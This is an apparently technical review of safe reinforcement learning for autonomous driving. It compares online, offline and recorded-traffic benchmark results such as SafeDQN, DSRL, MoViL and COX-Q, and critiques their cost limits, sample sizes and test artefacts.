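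If a policy crashes in 3 per cent of drives throughout training, about 5 per cent of its 100-drive tests will have no crashes and another 15 per cent will have one. The filter would typically keep only those tests, so the published crash rate would be 0 or 1 per cent instead of 3. The filter helped all the methods, so it doesn't explain SafeDQN's advantage, but SafeDQN's reported crash rates of zero are poor estimates of how often it crashes.

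The two constrained methods also had different crash-rate limits, 0.001 for SafeDQN and 0.01 for RCPO+. The difference has little effect while crashes are frequent. If 4 per cent of drives end in a crash, the excess that raises the multiplier is 0.039 for SafeDQN and 0.030 for RCPO+. When the crash rate is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, however, the multiplier falls for RCPO+ but keeps rising for SafeDQN. RCPO+ exceeded its limit in four of the six scenarios, even though that limit was looser. SafeDQN far exceeded its limit on Highway-Drive, and tests of 100 drives are too small to confirm that it met a limit of one crash in 1,000 in the other scenarios.

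Schmidt and colleagues tuned DQN's settings by hand and reused them for SafeDQN, but they mention no such tuning for PPO or RCPO+. Four runs is also a small number given how much the results vary. SafeDQN's return on the split, for example, was 132 with a spread of 55.

### How well the cost network recognised danger

To check the cost network separately, Schmidt and colleagues counted an action as high-risk if its estimated cost was above a threshold. Cost recall is the share of crash-causing actions that were rated high-risk. Cost precision is the share of high-risk actions that led to a crash in the next step.

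| Scenario | Cost recall | Cost precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway-Merge | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Highway-Drive | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Highway-Split | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On Highway-Drive, for every 100 actions that caused a crash, the network flagged 86, along with about 320 other actions that didn't immediately cause one. Schmidt and colleagues interpret low precision as excessive caution, but it could also result from early warnings. A network that correctly recognised every unavoidable crash five steps ahead would flag five actions per crash, and only the last would count as correct, for a precision of 0.2. By the same logic, a precision of 0.98 means the network almost never flagged an action before the final step.

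Both measures also come from the stored experience used to train the network, so they don't show how well it would recognise danger in new traffic.

### MetaDrive's safe-driving baselines

Li and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning method on MetaDrive's safe-driving task five times, for 500,000 steps, and tested it on new maps. The constrained methods had a cost limit of 1. Unlike PPO, SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience. Behaviour cloning copies a human driver from 36,000 recorded steps and involves no reinforcement learning. The last column shows the cost divided by the return, which in MetaDrive comes mostly from the distance covered.

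| Method | Test cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 3.38 | 80% | 1.0 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 3.33 | 21% | 1.7 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1.90 | 71% | 0.6 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1.82 | 48% | 0.7 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 1.71 | 21% | 0.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.00 | 1% | 1.0 |

All three constrained methods exceeded the cost limit by 71 to 90 per cent. Behaviour cloning had an average cost equal to the limit, but it reached the destination in only 1 per cent of drives. Its ratio of cost to return was about the same as that of SAC with a fixed penalty, which finished four drives in five. Constrained policy optimisation had the lowest cost of the reinforcement learning methods, partly because it didn't drive as far.

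Replacing the fixed penalty with a multiplier reduced the cost by 44 per cent for SAC and 45 per cent for PPO. The success rate fell from 80 to 71 per cent for SAC but rose from 21 to 48 per cent for PPO. PPO's low success rates may be partly due to the short training, since PPO learns only from fresh drives and therefore needs more of them.

These results are from the early 2020s, but the benchmark is still in use. Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 agents exceeded their limit of 25 by a wider margin.

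### Safe on the training maps only

Li and colleagues also varied the number of training maps for PPO with a fixed penalty and PPO with a multiplier. With few maps, both versions could have a low cost in training but a high cost on new maps. Training on more maps reduced the test cost.

A Lagrange multiplier can't correct overfitting to the training maps, because it responds only to the cost measured in training. If an agent memorises where the bends are on five maps and stops running off the road there, its training cost falls below the limit. The multiplier then falls too, which reduces the penalty for unsafe driving even though the low cost no longer shows that the agent drives carefully.

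### Aiming for no violations at all

In SafeRL-Kit (2022), Zhang and colleagues argued that a driving agent should, as far as possible, incur no cost at any step. They doubled MetaDrive's traffic density and trained five methods, each with five seeds and one million steps.

| Method | Success rate | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 73% | 12.91 |
| Recovery policy | 78% | 14.18 |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 9.23 |
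| Feasible actor-critic | 68% | 3.29 |
| Exact penalty optimisation | 73% | 4.29 |

No method brought the cost close to zero. The success rates differ by only ten percentage points, while the highest cost is more than four times the lowest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety layer's poor result to its simple linear prediction of cost and to looking only one step ahead. They suspect that errors in the estimated risk made the agent switch to the recovery policy at the wrong moments.

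The limit for the last four methods was 0.1, but it can't be compared directly with the episode costs in the table because it applies to discounted future cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan give a formula for converting between the two:

discounted limit = episode limit × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the fraction is 0.1, so a discounted limit of 0.1 corresponds to an episode cost of about 1 if the cost is spread evenly over a full-length drive. Even on this lenient reading, the best method exceeded its limit more than threefold.

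Exact penalty optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, goes back to a fixed weight but applies it differently from an ordinary fine. Training minimises

−Q + κ × max(0, Q_C − d)

so the agent pays nothing while its predicted cost is within the limit d, and κ times the excess once it is over. In theory, this has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier in the optimal solution. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, so κ still needs a trial. Zhang and colleagues used 5 and found that results hardly changed above a certain value, whereas the Lagrangian methods were sensitive to how fast the multiplier moved.

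Ending each drive at the first unsafe event made it too hard for agents to learn useful driving skills in these tasks.

### Checking the next five steps

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen et al., 2024) adds a constraint on the next five time steps to the usual limit on expected cost. Fixed rules on speed, time to collision and heading define which situations are safe, and a neural network learns to predict whether all five steps will be safe. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

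Hu and colleagues trained their agent on 20 MetaDrive maps and tested it on 20 new ones. It reached its destination in 91 per cent of drives, with an average cost of 1.31. They compared these results with those of eight other methods. Five of the eight have the same average scores as in SafeRL-Kit, to the second decimal place, so Hu and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the methods again. They trained for ten million steps, ten times as many as SafeRL-Kit, so the comparison with those five methods is weak, although they say that their method's reward had levelled off after 1.5 million steps.

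A further test with 50 drives per scenario is more informative. The table gives the success rate and the average episode cost.

| Scenario | PPO | PPO, Lagrangian | Exact penalty | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 98%, 3.10 | 98%, 0.04 | 94%, 0.88 | 100%, 0.02 |
| Sharp left turn | 100%, 3.70 | 78%, 1.82 | 52%, 0.58 | 100%, 0.12 |
| Roundabout | 80%, 4.70 | 78%, 1.82 | 72%, 0.60 | 94%, 0.88 |
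| Intersection | 86%, 1.32 | 92%, 1.82 | 86%, 0.46 | 100%, 0.64 |

PPO completed every sharp left turn but had an average cost of 3.70, so completion rate is a poor measure of how safely an agent drives. The agent trained with the exact penalty had a much lower cost but completed only about half of these turns, because it often left its lane to avoid other cars. The Lagrangian agent has the same cost, 1.82, in three scenarios, which may be a mistake in the published table.

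An average cost of 0.64 over 50 drives means a total of 32. Hu and colleagues attribute most of their agent's collisions at intersections and roundabouts to other cars running into it while it waited to give way. Their agent was more cautious there than the one with the exact penalty, and its cost was higher. Waiting is safe only if other drivers react to a stationary car, which depends on the simulator's traffic rules. A real car that stopped in the middle of a roundabout would also be in danger, though.

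An agent that scores 50 out of 50 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, and the difference between 86 and 92 per cent is only three drives.

### A perfect success rate on one road

Huang and colleagues' agent reached its destination in all ten MetaDrive test drives. They tested it on the same road it had trained on, and only the positions of the other vehicles changed from drive to drive. Given what Li and colleagues found about small sets of maps, the result is evidence that the agent could handle new traffic on a familiar road, but not that it could handle unfamiliar roads.

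The agent, SafeDreamer, learned a world model, a network that predicts what the car will observe next and how much reward and cost will follow. The policy then trained on imagined drives of 15 steps each, alongside four million steps in the simulator. When traffic ahead was dense, the car stopped, waited for it to clear and drove on. Waiting is sensible on a quiet road, but the car might never arrive if traffic stayed dense.

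Huang and colleagues generally set a cost limit of 2 for tasks with camera images, even though they were aiming for zero. Their cost model could predict a small cost in a perfectly safe situation, so a limit of zero might have ruled out every planned path.

### Turning and overtaking in SMARTS

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) ran the largest test in this section, with 2,000 drives for each SMARTS policy. Their method, COX-Q, changes how an agent explores. An exploring agent tries actions slightly different from those of its current policy, in a direction that might bring more reward. In a dangerous situation, that direction can also bring more cost. For example, accelerating towards a gap gains distance but makes a collision more likely. COX-Q removes the conflicting part of the change so that, by the agent's own estimates, the action it tries should raise the reward and lower the cost.

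Li, Kooij and Spaan compared COX-Q with four other methods. CPPOPID is a form of PPO with a controller-style multiplier, SACLag is a Lagrangian form of SAC, and CAL deliberately overestimates costs. TQC-ORAC uses the same kind of estimates as COX-Q but explores without removing such conflicts. In the table, the first number is how many drives ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it, and the second is how many ran out of time.

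| Scenario | CPPOPID | SACLag | CAL | TQC-ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 430, 0 | 196, 2 | 193, 1 | 100, 887 | 103, 0 |
| Intersection | 214, 0 | 53, 0 | 24, 1 | 19, 12 | 14, 0 |
| T-junction | 289, 0 | 81, 0 | 36, 17 | 33, 86 | 21, 5 |

Each of these unsafe endings adds a cost of 10, and the limit on average episode cost was 0.01, so a policy could have at most two in 2,000 drives without exceeding it. Every policy in the table had more. COX-Q came closest at the intersection, with 14. It had 103 when overtaking, although the sudden lane changes there may have made some of these collisions unavoidable.

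TQC-ORAC and COX-Q had almost the same number of unsafe endings when overtaking, but TQC-ORAC ran out of time in 44 per cent of its drives. Of its drives that didn't time out, 9 per cent ended unsafely, compared with 5 per cent for COX-Q. TQC-ORAC's hesitation in this scenario greatly reduced its progress without making it any safer than COX-Q.

The 2,000 drives measure each finished policy fairly precisely, but each method was trained only once, and the ranking might change with another seed. The difference between 14 and 19 at the intersection could be chance even for these two trained policies. The gap between COX-Q and CPPOPID is far too large to be chance, but CPPOPID learns only from fresh drives, and 512,000 steps is a short training run for such a method.

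COX-Q wasn't always the safest during training. At the intersection, it had 1,123 collisions and road departures, while CAL had 739. If the step count covers all the parallel simulations, COX-Q had one such event about every two minutes of simulated driving, which is too often for training on real streets.

### Single-manoeuvre studies from 2025

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to merge from a one-lane ramp. A learned policy picks a manoeuvre, such as accelerating or moving left, and a conventional planner works out the steering and acceleration. Before the car acts, the planner simulates the manoeuvre and compares the resulting path with the predicted positions of other cars. If the comparison shows a collision, a shield blocks the manoeuvre.

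The cost covers a predicted collision, reaching the end of the ramp without merging, and finding the target lane occupied. An agent that avoids collisions by waiting forever would therefore still incur a cost, unlike SafeDQN on its merge. A set of rules calculates the cost limit from the traffic density and the user's appetite for risk, so two agents can both stay within their limits even if one is less safe than the other.

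Li, Yuan and colleagues report that, at several traffic densities, their method had significantly fewer safety violations than the methods they compared it with, with no loss of traffic efficiency. They also report fewer violations during training, because the shield intervenes before the agent has learned to avoid danger. The results are for the policy, planner and shield together, and the shield's effectiveness depends on how accurately it predicts what the other cars will do.

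In the 2025 left-turn study by Leng and colleagues, all four comparison methods had negative average returns, so an agent could beat them all and still drive poorly.

### Patterns by manoeuvre

The next table gives the range of results across methods for each manoeuvre. The columns use different measures and traffic, so results can only be compared within a column.

| Manoeuvre | Crash rate, Schmidt and colleagues | Success rate, Hu and colleagues | Unsafe endings, Li, Kooij and Spaan |
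|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving or overtaking | 16–20% | – | 5–22% |
| Left turn | 0–8% | 52–100% | 1–11% at the intersection, 1–14% at the T-junction |
| Roundabout | 0–18% | 72–94% | – |
| Merging from a ramp | 0–2% | 94–100% | – |

Of Schmidt and colleagues' scenarios, highway driving was the only one in which every method crashed often. In SMARTS, every method performed worst at overtaking. Simulated vehicles rarely hit the ego vehicle from behind, so much of the danger in these scenarios comes from vehicles ahead, which make emergency stops in one simulator and sudden lane changes in the other.

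The methods differ more clearly on left turns. In all three studies, at least one method made the turn with few or no unsafe events while another did badly under the same conditions, so the task was achievable and the training method mattered.

At roundabouts, agents had trouble combining safety with progress. SafeDQN avoided crashes but failed to finish at least 28 per cent of its drives, while PPO scored far more points but crashed in 18 per cent of its drives. The agent of Hu and colleagues had its lowest success rate and highest cost there, partly because it was hit while waiting.

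Merging results differed widely between two studies. On the ramp of Hu and colleagues, every method succeeded in at least 94 per cent of drives. In the merge of Schmidt and colleagues, no method averaged half of the 100 points for reaching the goal. They attribute the low scores to their action set, which they think suits highways poorly when the agent always takes the action it rates best. Heavier traffic is another likely reason. Under the standard settings of Hu and colleagues, each kilometre of lane holds 12 cars averaging 30 km/h, so one passes about every ten seconds. In the scenarios of Schmidt and colleagues, a car may arrive every 1.7 to 5 seconds.

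## Results of agents trained from fixed datasets

The agents in the previous section crashed while learning, which would be unacceptable on a public street. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training only on records of what a car observed, what it did, and the reward and cost that followed.

An agent trained only on a fixed dataset cannot correct its mistakes through new experience. Suppose that every recorded driver waited for a gap of at least 60 metres before turning left. A network trained on these drives will still estimate how well entering a 25-metre gap would turn out, but that estimate is a guess. An agent that learns by driving would try the short gap, crash and lower its estimate, whereas an offline agent never gets that correction. Training also pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, so overestimates are the errors most likely to affect its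 driving. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, describe the same problem, in which agents exploit areas the dataset doesn't cover and then behave unsafely in new situations.

Pure imitation has a milder version of this problem. A policy that steers slightly wide in a bend ends up closer to the edge of the road than any driver in the dataset did. It has no example of how to get back, so its next error may well be larger.

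### Nine driving tasks

DSRL, an offline benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has become a common test for these methods. It covers 38 tasks, most of them for simulated robots. The nine driving tasks use MetaDrive and combine three levels of road difficulty (easy, medium and hard) with three traffic densities (sparse, mean and dense). Each driving task comes with 1,000 recorded drives of up to 1,000 time steps, or at most 28 hours of driving at ten steps per second.

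The recorded drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with settings that make some more aggressive than others. The benchmark's general procedure for preparing datasets also removes some drives when many others have nearly the same return and cost, so the share of dangerous drives in the data doesn't show how often these drivers were dangerous.

Liu and colleagues score a policy with two formulas:

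normalised reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalised cost = C / d

Here R and C are the policy's average return and episode cost in the test, d is the cost limit, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. If the recorded returns run from 50 to 350, a policy that averages 200 has a normalised reward of 0.5. In most of the driving datasets the highest returns rise with cost, so the best recorded return may come from a dangerous drive, and a policy that stays within the cost limit may be unable to reach 1. Each task has its own scale, so a higher score on medium roads than on easy ones doesn't mean the agent drives better there.

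Each method trains under cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, with three seeds per limit, and each trained policy drives 20 test episodes. A published score is thus an average over 180 episodes, so a low cost under a loose limit can hide a violation of a strict one.

### What a limit of 10 allows

Converting the limit to seconds requires the length of a time step. ALF, a separate software library that runs MetaDrive, advances the simulation by 0.1 seconds per action, in five steps of 0.02 seconds. DSRL installs its own copy of MetaDrive, which might use a different value. If a time step also lasts 0.1 seconds in DSRL, and every step with a collision, off-road driving or speeding adds 1 toward the limit, then a limit of 10 allows an average of one second of violation per drive, and limits of 20 and 40 allow two and four seconds.

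The limit counts a second of speeding, which is trivial, the same as a second of pushing against another car, which is an accident. Because the limit applies to the average across drives, it also permits ten seconds off the road in one drive out of ten.

The limit is even looser for events that end the drive, because such an event can add only 1 to the cost, however serious it is. A policy that drove off the road and ended the episode in every test would have a normalised cost of 0.1 and would count as safe under the benchmark.

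### Unsafe or barely moving

The table gives the averages over the nine driving tasks from the journal version of the benchmark (2024). The last column counts the tasks on which the normalised cost, averaged over the three limits, was below 1.

| Method | How it learns | Reward | Cost | Tasks rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | Reweights recorded actions to raise reward within the limit | 0.58 | 2.77 | 0 of 9 |
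| BCQ-Lag | Estimates reward and cost, with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.54 | 2.05 | 1 of 9 |
| BC-All | Copies all drives | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | Predicts the next action from a requested return and cost | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 |
| BC-Safe | Copies only the drives within the limit | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 |
| BEAR-Lag | Estimates reward and cost, with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.02 | 0.39 | 9 of 9 |
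| CPQ | Treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | −0.06 | 0.06 | 9 of 9 |

Of the six methods other than CDT, three earn a moderate reward but incur more than twice the permitted cost, and three stay within the limit but earn little or no reward. CDT matches the reward of BC-All at less than half the cost, though its cost reached 2.41 times the limit on medium roads with dense traffic.

BC-Safe passes when its cost is averaged over all nine tasks, but it counts as unsafe in the preprint by Liu and colleagues, which averages only three of them. One of the three is hard roads with sparse traffic, where BC-Safe's cost of 3.25 raised the preprint average to 1.20. The 3.25 cost is striking because BC-Safe had copied only drives within the limit. The policy may have drifted into situations that those drives did not include.

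### Why the methods split

Liu and colleagues blame errors in the estimated cost. A small error rarely changes the result much in ordinary offline learning, but with a cost limit it can determine whether the agent is penalized at all.

A Lagrange multiplier shows how this happens. Offline there are no fresh drives in which to measure the cost, so the multiplier has to respond to an estimate. Take a limit of 10:

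- The true cost is 25, but the network predicts 8. The multiplier falls towards zero and the policy goes on driving dangerously.
- The true cost is 5, but the network predicts 30. The multiplier keeps rising, and the policy gives up more and more reward to fix a problem it doesn't have.

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use the same Lagrange multiplier rule with the same settings, but BCQ-Lag ended at twice the safety limit and BEAR-Lag earned almost no reward. The difference must come from the underlying learning methods, including how they estimate the value of actions missing from the data.

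CPQ fails because of its design, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. This is sensible in moderation, but if the network classifies almost every action as unfamiliar, the agent has no useful actions left.

### Methods that ask whether danger is still avoidable

Several newer methods estimate whether the car can still avoid every future violation, rather than estimating total cost. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, with no room to swerve. Its cost is zero because it hasn't hit anything yet, but even if it brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit the lorry in just under 0.6 seconds.

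*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds the set of safe situations in layers. Layer 0 contains every situation without a current violation. Layer 1 keeps those from which some action leads to layer 0, layer 2 keeps those from which some action leads to layer 1, and so on. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car behind the lorry is included up to layer 5 and excluded at layer 6. The method, MoViL, computes between 20 and 100 layers, which would correspond to looking two to ten seconds ahead.

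Offline, the method can't try out actions, so it learns each layer from recorded steps. A step is a positive example if it involved no violation and led to a situation in the layer before. A network estimates how often recorded drivers in a given situation took such a step, and the situation generally stays in the set if the estimate is at least 10 per cent. Each layer's target is yes or no, which is easier to learn than the discounted danger score some other methods use. That score shrinks as the danger gets further away, so small errors can change whether a situation is judged safe.

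MoViL learns to drive by plain imitation. It copies the 20% of drives with the highest returns among recorded drives with a cost of at most 10. A safety network checks each proposed action before the car acts. If the action fails the check, the car compares it with nine random variations and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a method called FOCAL. A network estimates the worst violation ahead. Training improves the reward where the network predicts no violation and reduces the danger where it predicts one. In both cases, the policy has to stay close to the recorded actions. During a drive, the policy generates several candidate actions, which vary less the closer the car is to danger. It discards those that look unsafe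 and takes the most rewarding of the rest.

### The same methods in different papers

Both papers are from November 2026. Keswani and colleagues set the cost limit at 5 and Wang and Zhang set it at 10, so their normalised costs aren't directly comparable. Multiplying each normalised cost by its paper's limit recovers the average cost per drive. The table gives this average for the papers' own methods and for three rival methods that appear in both. FISOR is an earlier method based on avoidable danger. LSPC, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), learns a compact code for safe recorded actions and then looks for high reward within that code.

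Koirala and colleagues averaged normalised cost over limits of 10, 20 and 40. Their method doesn't depend on the limit, so a cost of C per drive gives a normalised cost of C × (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40)/3, or about C/17.

| Method | Tested by | Limit | Reward | Normalised cost | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | Wang and Zhang | 10 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
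| LSPC | Koirala and colleagues | 10, 20, 40 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 5.0 |
| LSPC | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 6.1 |
| LSPC | Wang and Zhang | 10 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 10.9 |
| FISOR | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| FISOR | Wang and Zhang | 10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| CPQ | Keswani and colleagues | 5 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| CPQ | Wang and Zhang | 10 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

LSPC looks safe in its own paper and unsafe in the other two. The stricter limit used by Keswani and colleagues explains most of the gap with their result, since a cost of 5.0 is already at their limit of 5. Wang and Zhang measured about twice the cost that Koirala and colleagues reported, which the limit can't explain, but different settings or a few bad runs might. FISOR's cost also differs by a factor of three between the two November papers.

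MoViL's cost is less than a tenth of FOCAL's, a larger gap than any of these discrepancies, and its reward is higher. MoViL is therefore probably better on these tasks, although neither paper tested the other's method. If each step in violation adds at least 1 to the cost, an average cost of 0.3 means that at most 30 per cent of drives contained a violation.

MoViL's lead over LSPC is less clear. In Wang and Zhang's tests, LSPC exceeded the cost limit on four of the nine tasks. On the other five, it earned at least as much reward as MoViL, and usually more. Someone who accepted a cost of 10 per drive would choose LSPC for those five tasks.

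On the driving tasks, FOCAL had about the same reward as FISOR but nearly three times the safety cost. It did better on the robot tasks and ran faster. For 1,000 steps on a walking robot, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds and FISOR took about 18. However, FISOR's speed of about 18 milliseconds per decision would be fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions per second.

CPQ may be less safe than its low cost implies. It averaged a cost of 1.2 per drive in both papers, while a parked car would rarely incur any. This average would be consistent with a car that soon leaves the road, ending the drive. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether this happened, because they don't include the share of cars that reached their destination or how the other drives ended.

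It is also unclear how much of MoViL's result comes from its safety check. On eight robot tasks, Wang and Zhang found that the copied policy had a higher reward without the check, with a cost close to the limit. They did not report this comparison for driving. MoViL's reward is about three times that of BC-Safe in the original benchmark, and copying only the best fifth of the low-cost drives may account for much of the difference.

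### Three runs of 20 drives

Both November papers report results from three training runs per method on each task, with 20 test drives for each trained policy. On two of the easy tasks, MoViL's normalised cost was 0.00, which is consistent with up to about three violating steps across the 60 drives. Even if those drives contained no violations, the underlying rate could be up to 5 per cent of drives, an estimate that treats the three policies as one.

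An average cost below the limit can also include unsafe runs. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL stayed within its cost limit on every task. On easy roads with medium traffic, its three runs averaged a normalised cost of 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Three numbers between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.50, so at least one of the three policies must have exceeded the limit. The same reasoning shows that at least one run was unsafe on hard roads with sparse traffic, and at least one on hard roads with medium traffic.

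Choosing settings brings back some of the trial and error that offline learning was supposed to remove, and on a real road each trial would put an untested policy in traffic. Liu and colleagues tuned their methods by driving in the simulator, to see the best each could achieve. They point out that there is no settled way to tune such methods without new driving. Wang and Zhang tried several values for the 10 per cent threshold on three tasks, one of them a driving task, and chose one that balanced reward and cost well.

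### Data from simulated drivers

The recorded drivers all follow versions of one formula, which makes them unusually easy to copy. They react instantly and never get distracted. If the surrounding traffic also runs on MetaDrive's default rules, the data mostly show interactions between cars that follow the same formula. A policy can learn to drive among such cars from this data, but the data contain few examples of how people hesitate, misjudge a gap or recover from a mistake.

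The simulated drivers also affect which violations make up the cost. The IDM is built to avoid hitting the car ahead, so much of the recorded cost may come from speeding and running wide in bends. Liu and colleagues don't break the cost down by type. Wang and Zhang describe it as covering only collisions and off-road driving, not speeding. If speeding does account for much of the cost, a method could reduce it sharply just by slowing down, without getting better at avoiding other cars.

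These datasets also contain plenty of bad driving with an exact cost attached to every step, which real-world datasets would mostly lack. Liu and colleagues could make their drivers as reckless as they liked because the driving was simulated. A company that recorded its own careful drivers would have very few collisions to learn from, so its cost network would have to extrapolate in the situations that matter most. The benchmark includes filters that remove chosen kinds of drives, and Liu and colleagues used them to test robots on incomplete data but did not report such tests for driving. In their preprint, they asked other researchers to contribute real-world datasets.

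## Tests on recorded traffic and in self-play

In all the results so far, formulas or scripts drove the other cars. Test scenes can also come from recordings of real traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 570 hours of driving in six American cities, and nuPlan 1,282 hours from four cities. Researchers cut these recordings into short scenes. A typical Waymo scene lasts 9.1 seconds, at ten frames per second.

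Four steps turn a scene into a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what happens next:

1. The simulator builds the lanes and road edges from the recorded map, and places every road user where it was at the start.
2. One recorded car becomes the ego vehicle, and its goal is a point that the human driver reached.
3. The agent drives towards the goal at its own speed and along its own path.
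4. The other cars either repeat their recorded paths, which is called log replay, or react to the ego vehicle.

Li and colleagues built both log replay and reactive traffic into MetaDrive. In log replay, the other cars repeat what people did in response to the human who was driving the ego vehicle, so they don't respond to the agent. In the reactive version, the other cars start from their recorded positions and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), so they respond to the agent but no longer drive like the people in the recording.

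### A replayed car that can't brake

Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. The driver in front kept this speed for four seconds and then braked for a junction. An agent now drives the front car and brakes immediately at 3 m/s², while the rear car replays its recorded motion. After t seconds, the agent's car is 1.5t² metres behind the front car's recorded position, and the rear car is still 20 metres behind that position. The cars collide when 1.5t² = 20, after 3.7 seconds, with the agent's car travelling at 4 m/s and the rear car still at 15 m/s.

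A human follower who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would have used only 15 of the 20 metres. The collision is therefore an artefact of the test and should count against neither car. If the ego vehicle is penalised for it, the agent learns to brake no earlier than the human driver it replaced.

Distelzweig and colleagues adopt nuPlan's approach and separate collisions by fault:

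| Type of contact | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is stationary | No |
| The ego vehicle hits a stationary vehicle | Yes |
| The ego vehicle closes in on a moving vehicle ahead | Yes |
| The other vehicle is behind | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lane |
| Side-on contact | Only if the ego vehicle is changing lane |
| Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

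Under these rules, the agent in the example is not at fault, but it still scores zero because any collision ends the drive and a drive that doesn't reach its goal gets no points. An agent is also not at fault if it brakes hard on an empty road for no reason and gets hit from behind.

Log replay can also put the agent at fault for collisions that a real driver would have prevented. For example, the recorded human driver may have slowed down, letting another car turn across the road. If the agent doesn't slow down, the replayed car turns anyway, and the agent hits it. Pedestrians in this benchmark follow their recordings even when the cars react, so they can't stop for the ego vehicle, yet any contact with them counts as its fault.

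Reactive traffic can make safe human driving score badly. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) lists a nuPlan test in which the ego vehicle follows the recorded human path while the other cars react. This path scored only 85.69 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The other cars follow a formula and are no longer where the human driver saw them, so a path that was safe when it was recorded can now lead to a collision.

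### From generated maps to Waymo scenes

Li and colleagues used MetaDrive to test whether agents trained on generated maps could drive in recorded scenes. They took 1,000 Waymo scenes for training and 100 others for testing, and ran three experiments:

- **More real scenes.** They trained agents on nine training sets of different sizes, all from Waymo data. Larger sets led to better results on the test scenes.
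- **More generated maps.** They took agents trained on generated maps and tested them on the Waymo scenes. Agents that had seen a greater variety of generated maps did no better.
- **A mixture.** They trained agents on sets of 100 scenes, of which 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent were real. The larger the real share, the higher the success rate on real scenes.

The third experiment is the most informative because the number of scenes stayed the same, so the improvement can't have come from extra data. Li and colleagues conclude that training scenes need to resemble the scenes in which the agent will drive.

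The experiments don't show which kind of resemblance matters, road layout or traffic behavior. Traffic on the generated maps followed the IDM, while traffic in the Waymo scenes replayed recorded paths. An agent moving from one to the other therefore met both new road layouts and cars that no longer braked for it. Separating the two causes would require testing the same agents on the Waymo maps with IDM traffic.

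People had picked the test scenes by hand, while the training set still contained faulty recordings. This is probably why agents trained on more than 100 scenes did slightly better in the test than in training.

### Predicting the next violation

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained constrained agents directly on recorded scenes and tested whether an agent drives better if it also receives a forecast of when it will next do something unsafe.

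A separate network makes the forecast. After each training drive, the program labels every time step with the number of steps until the next violation, capped at 60. If the car hits something at step 50, step 40 gets the label 10. The program sorts the labels into 30 bins of two steps each, and the network learns to predict the probability of each bin from the current observation. The policy receives these 30 probabilities along with its usual observation.

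The labels come from the agent's own past drives, including early ones in which it drove badly, so the forecast partly reflects how soon earlier versions of the policy would have crashed. Each forecast takes 52 milliseconds on average. Keswani and Bhattacharyya call this minimal, but it is about half of the time between decisions for a car that makes ten per second.

The tests used 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from each dataset, and all the nuPlan scenes came from Boston. MetaDrive ran the scenes with reactive traffic. The cost rises by 2 for every time step with a collision and by 2 for every time step off the road. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the ordinary agent first, then the result for the agent with the forecast. CRPO switches between improving the reward and reducing the cost, and P3O is a version of PPO with an exact penalty.

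| Method | Waymo success | Waymo cost | nuPlan success | nuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO, controller-style multiplier | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| CRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
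| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

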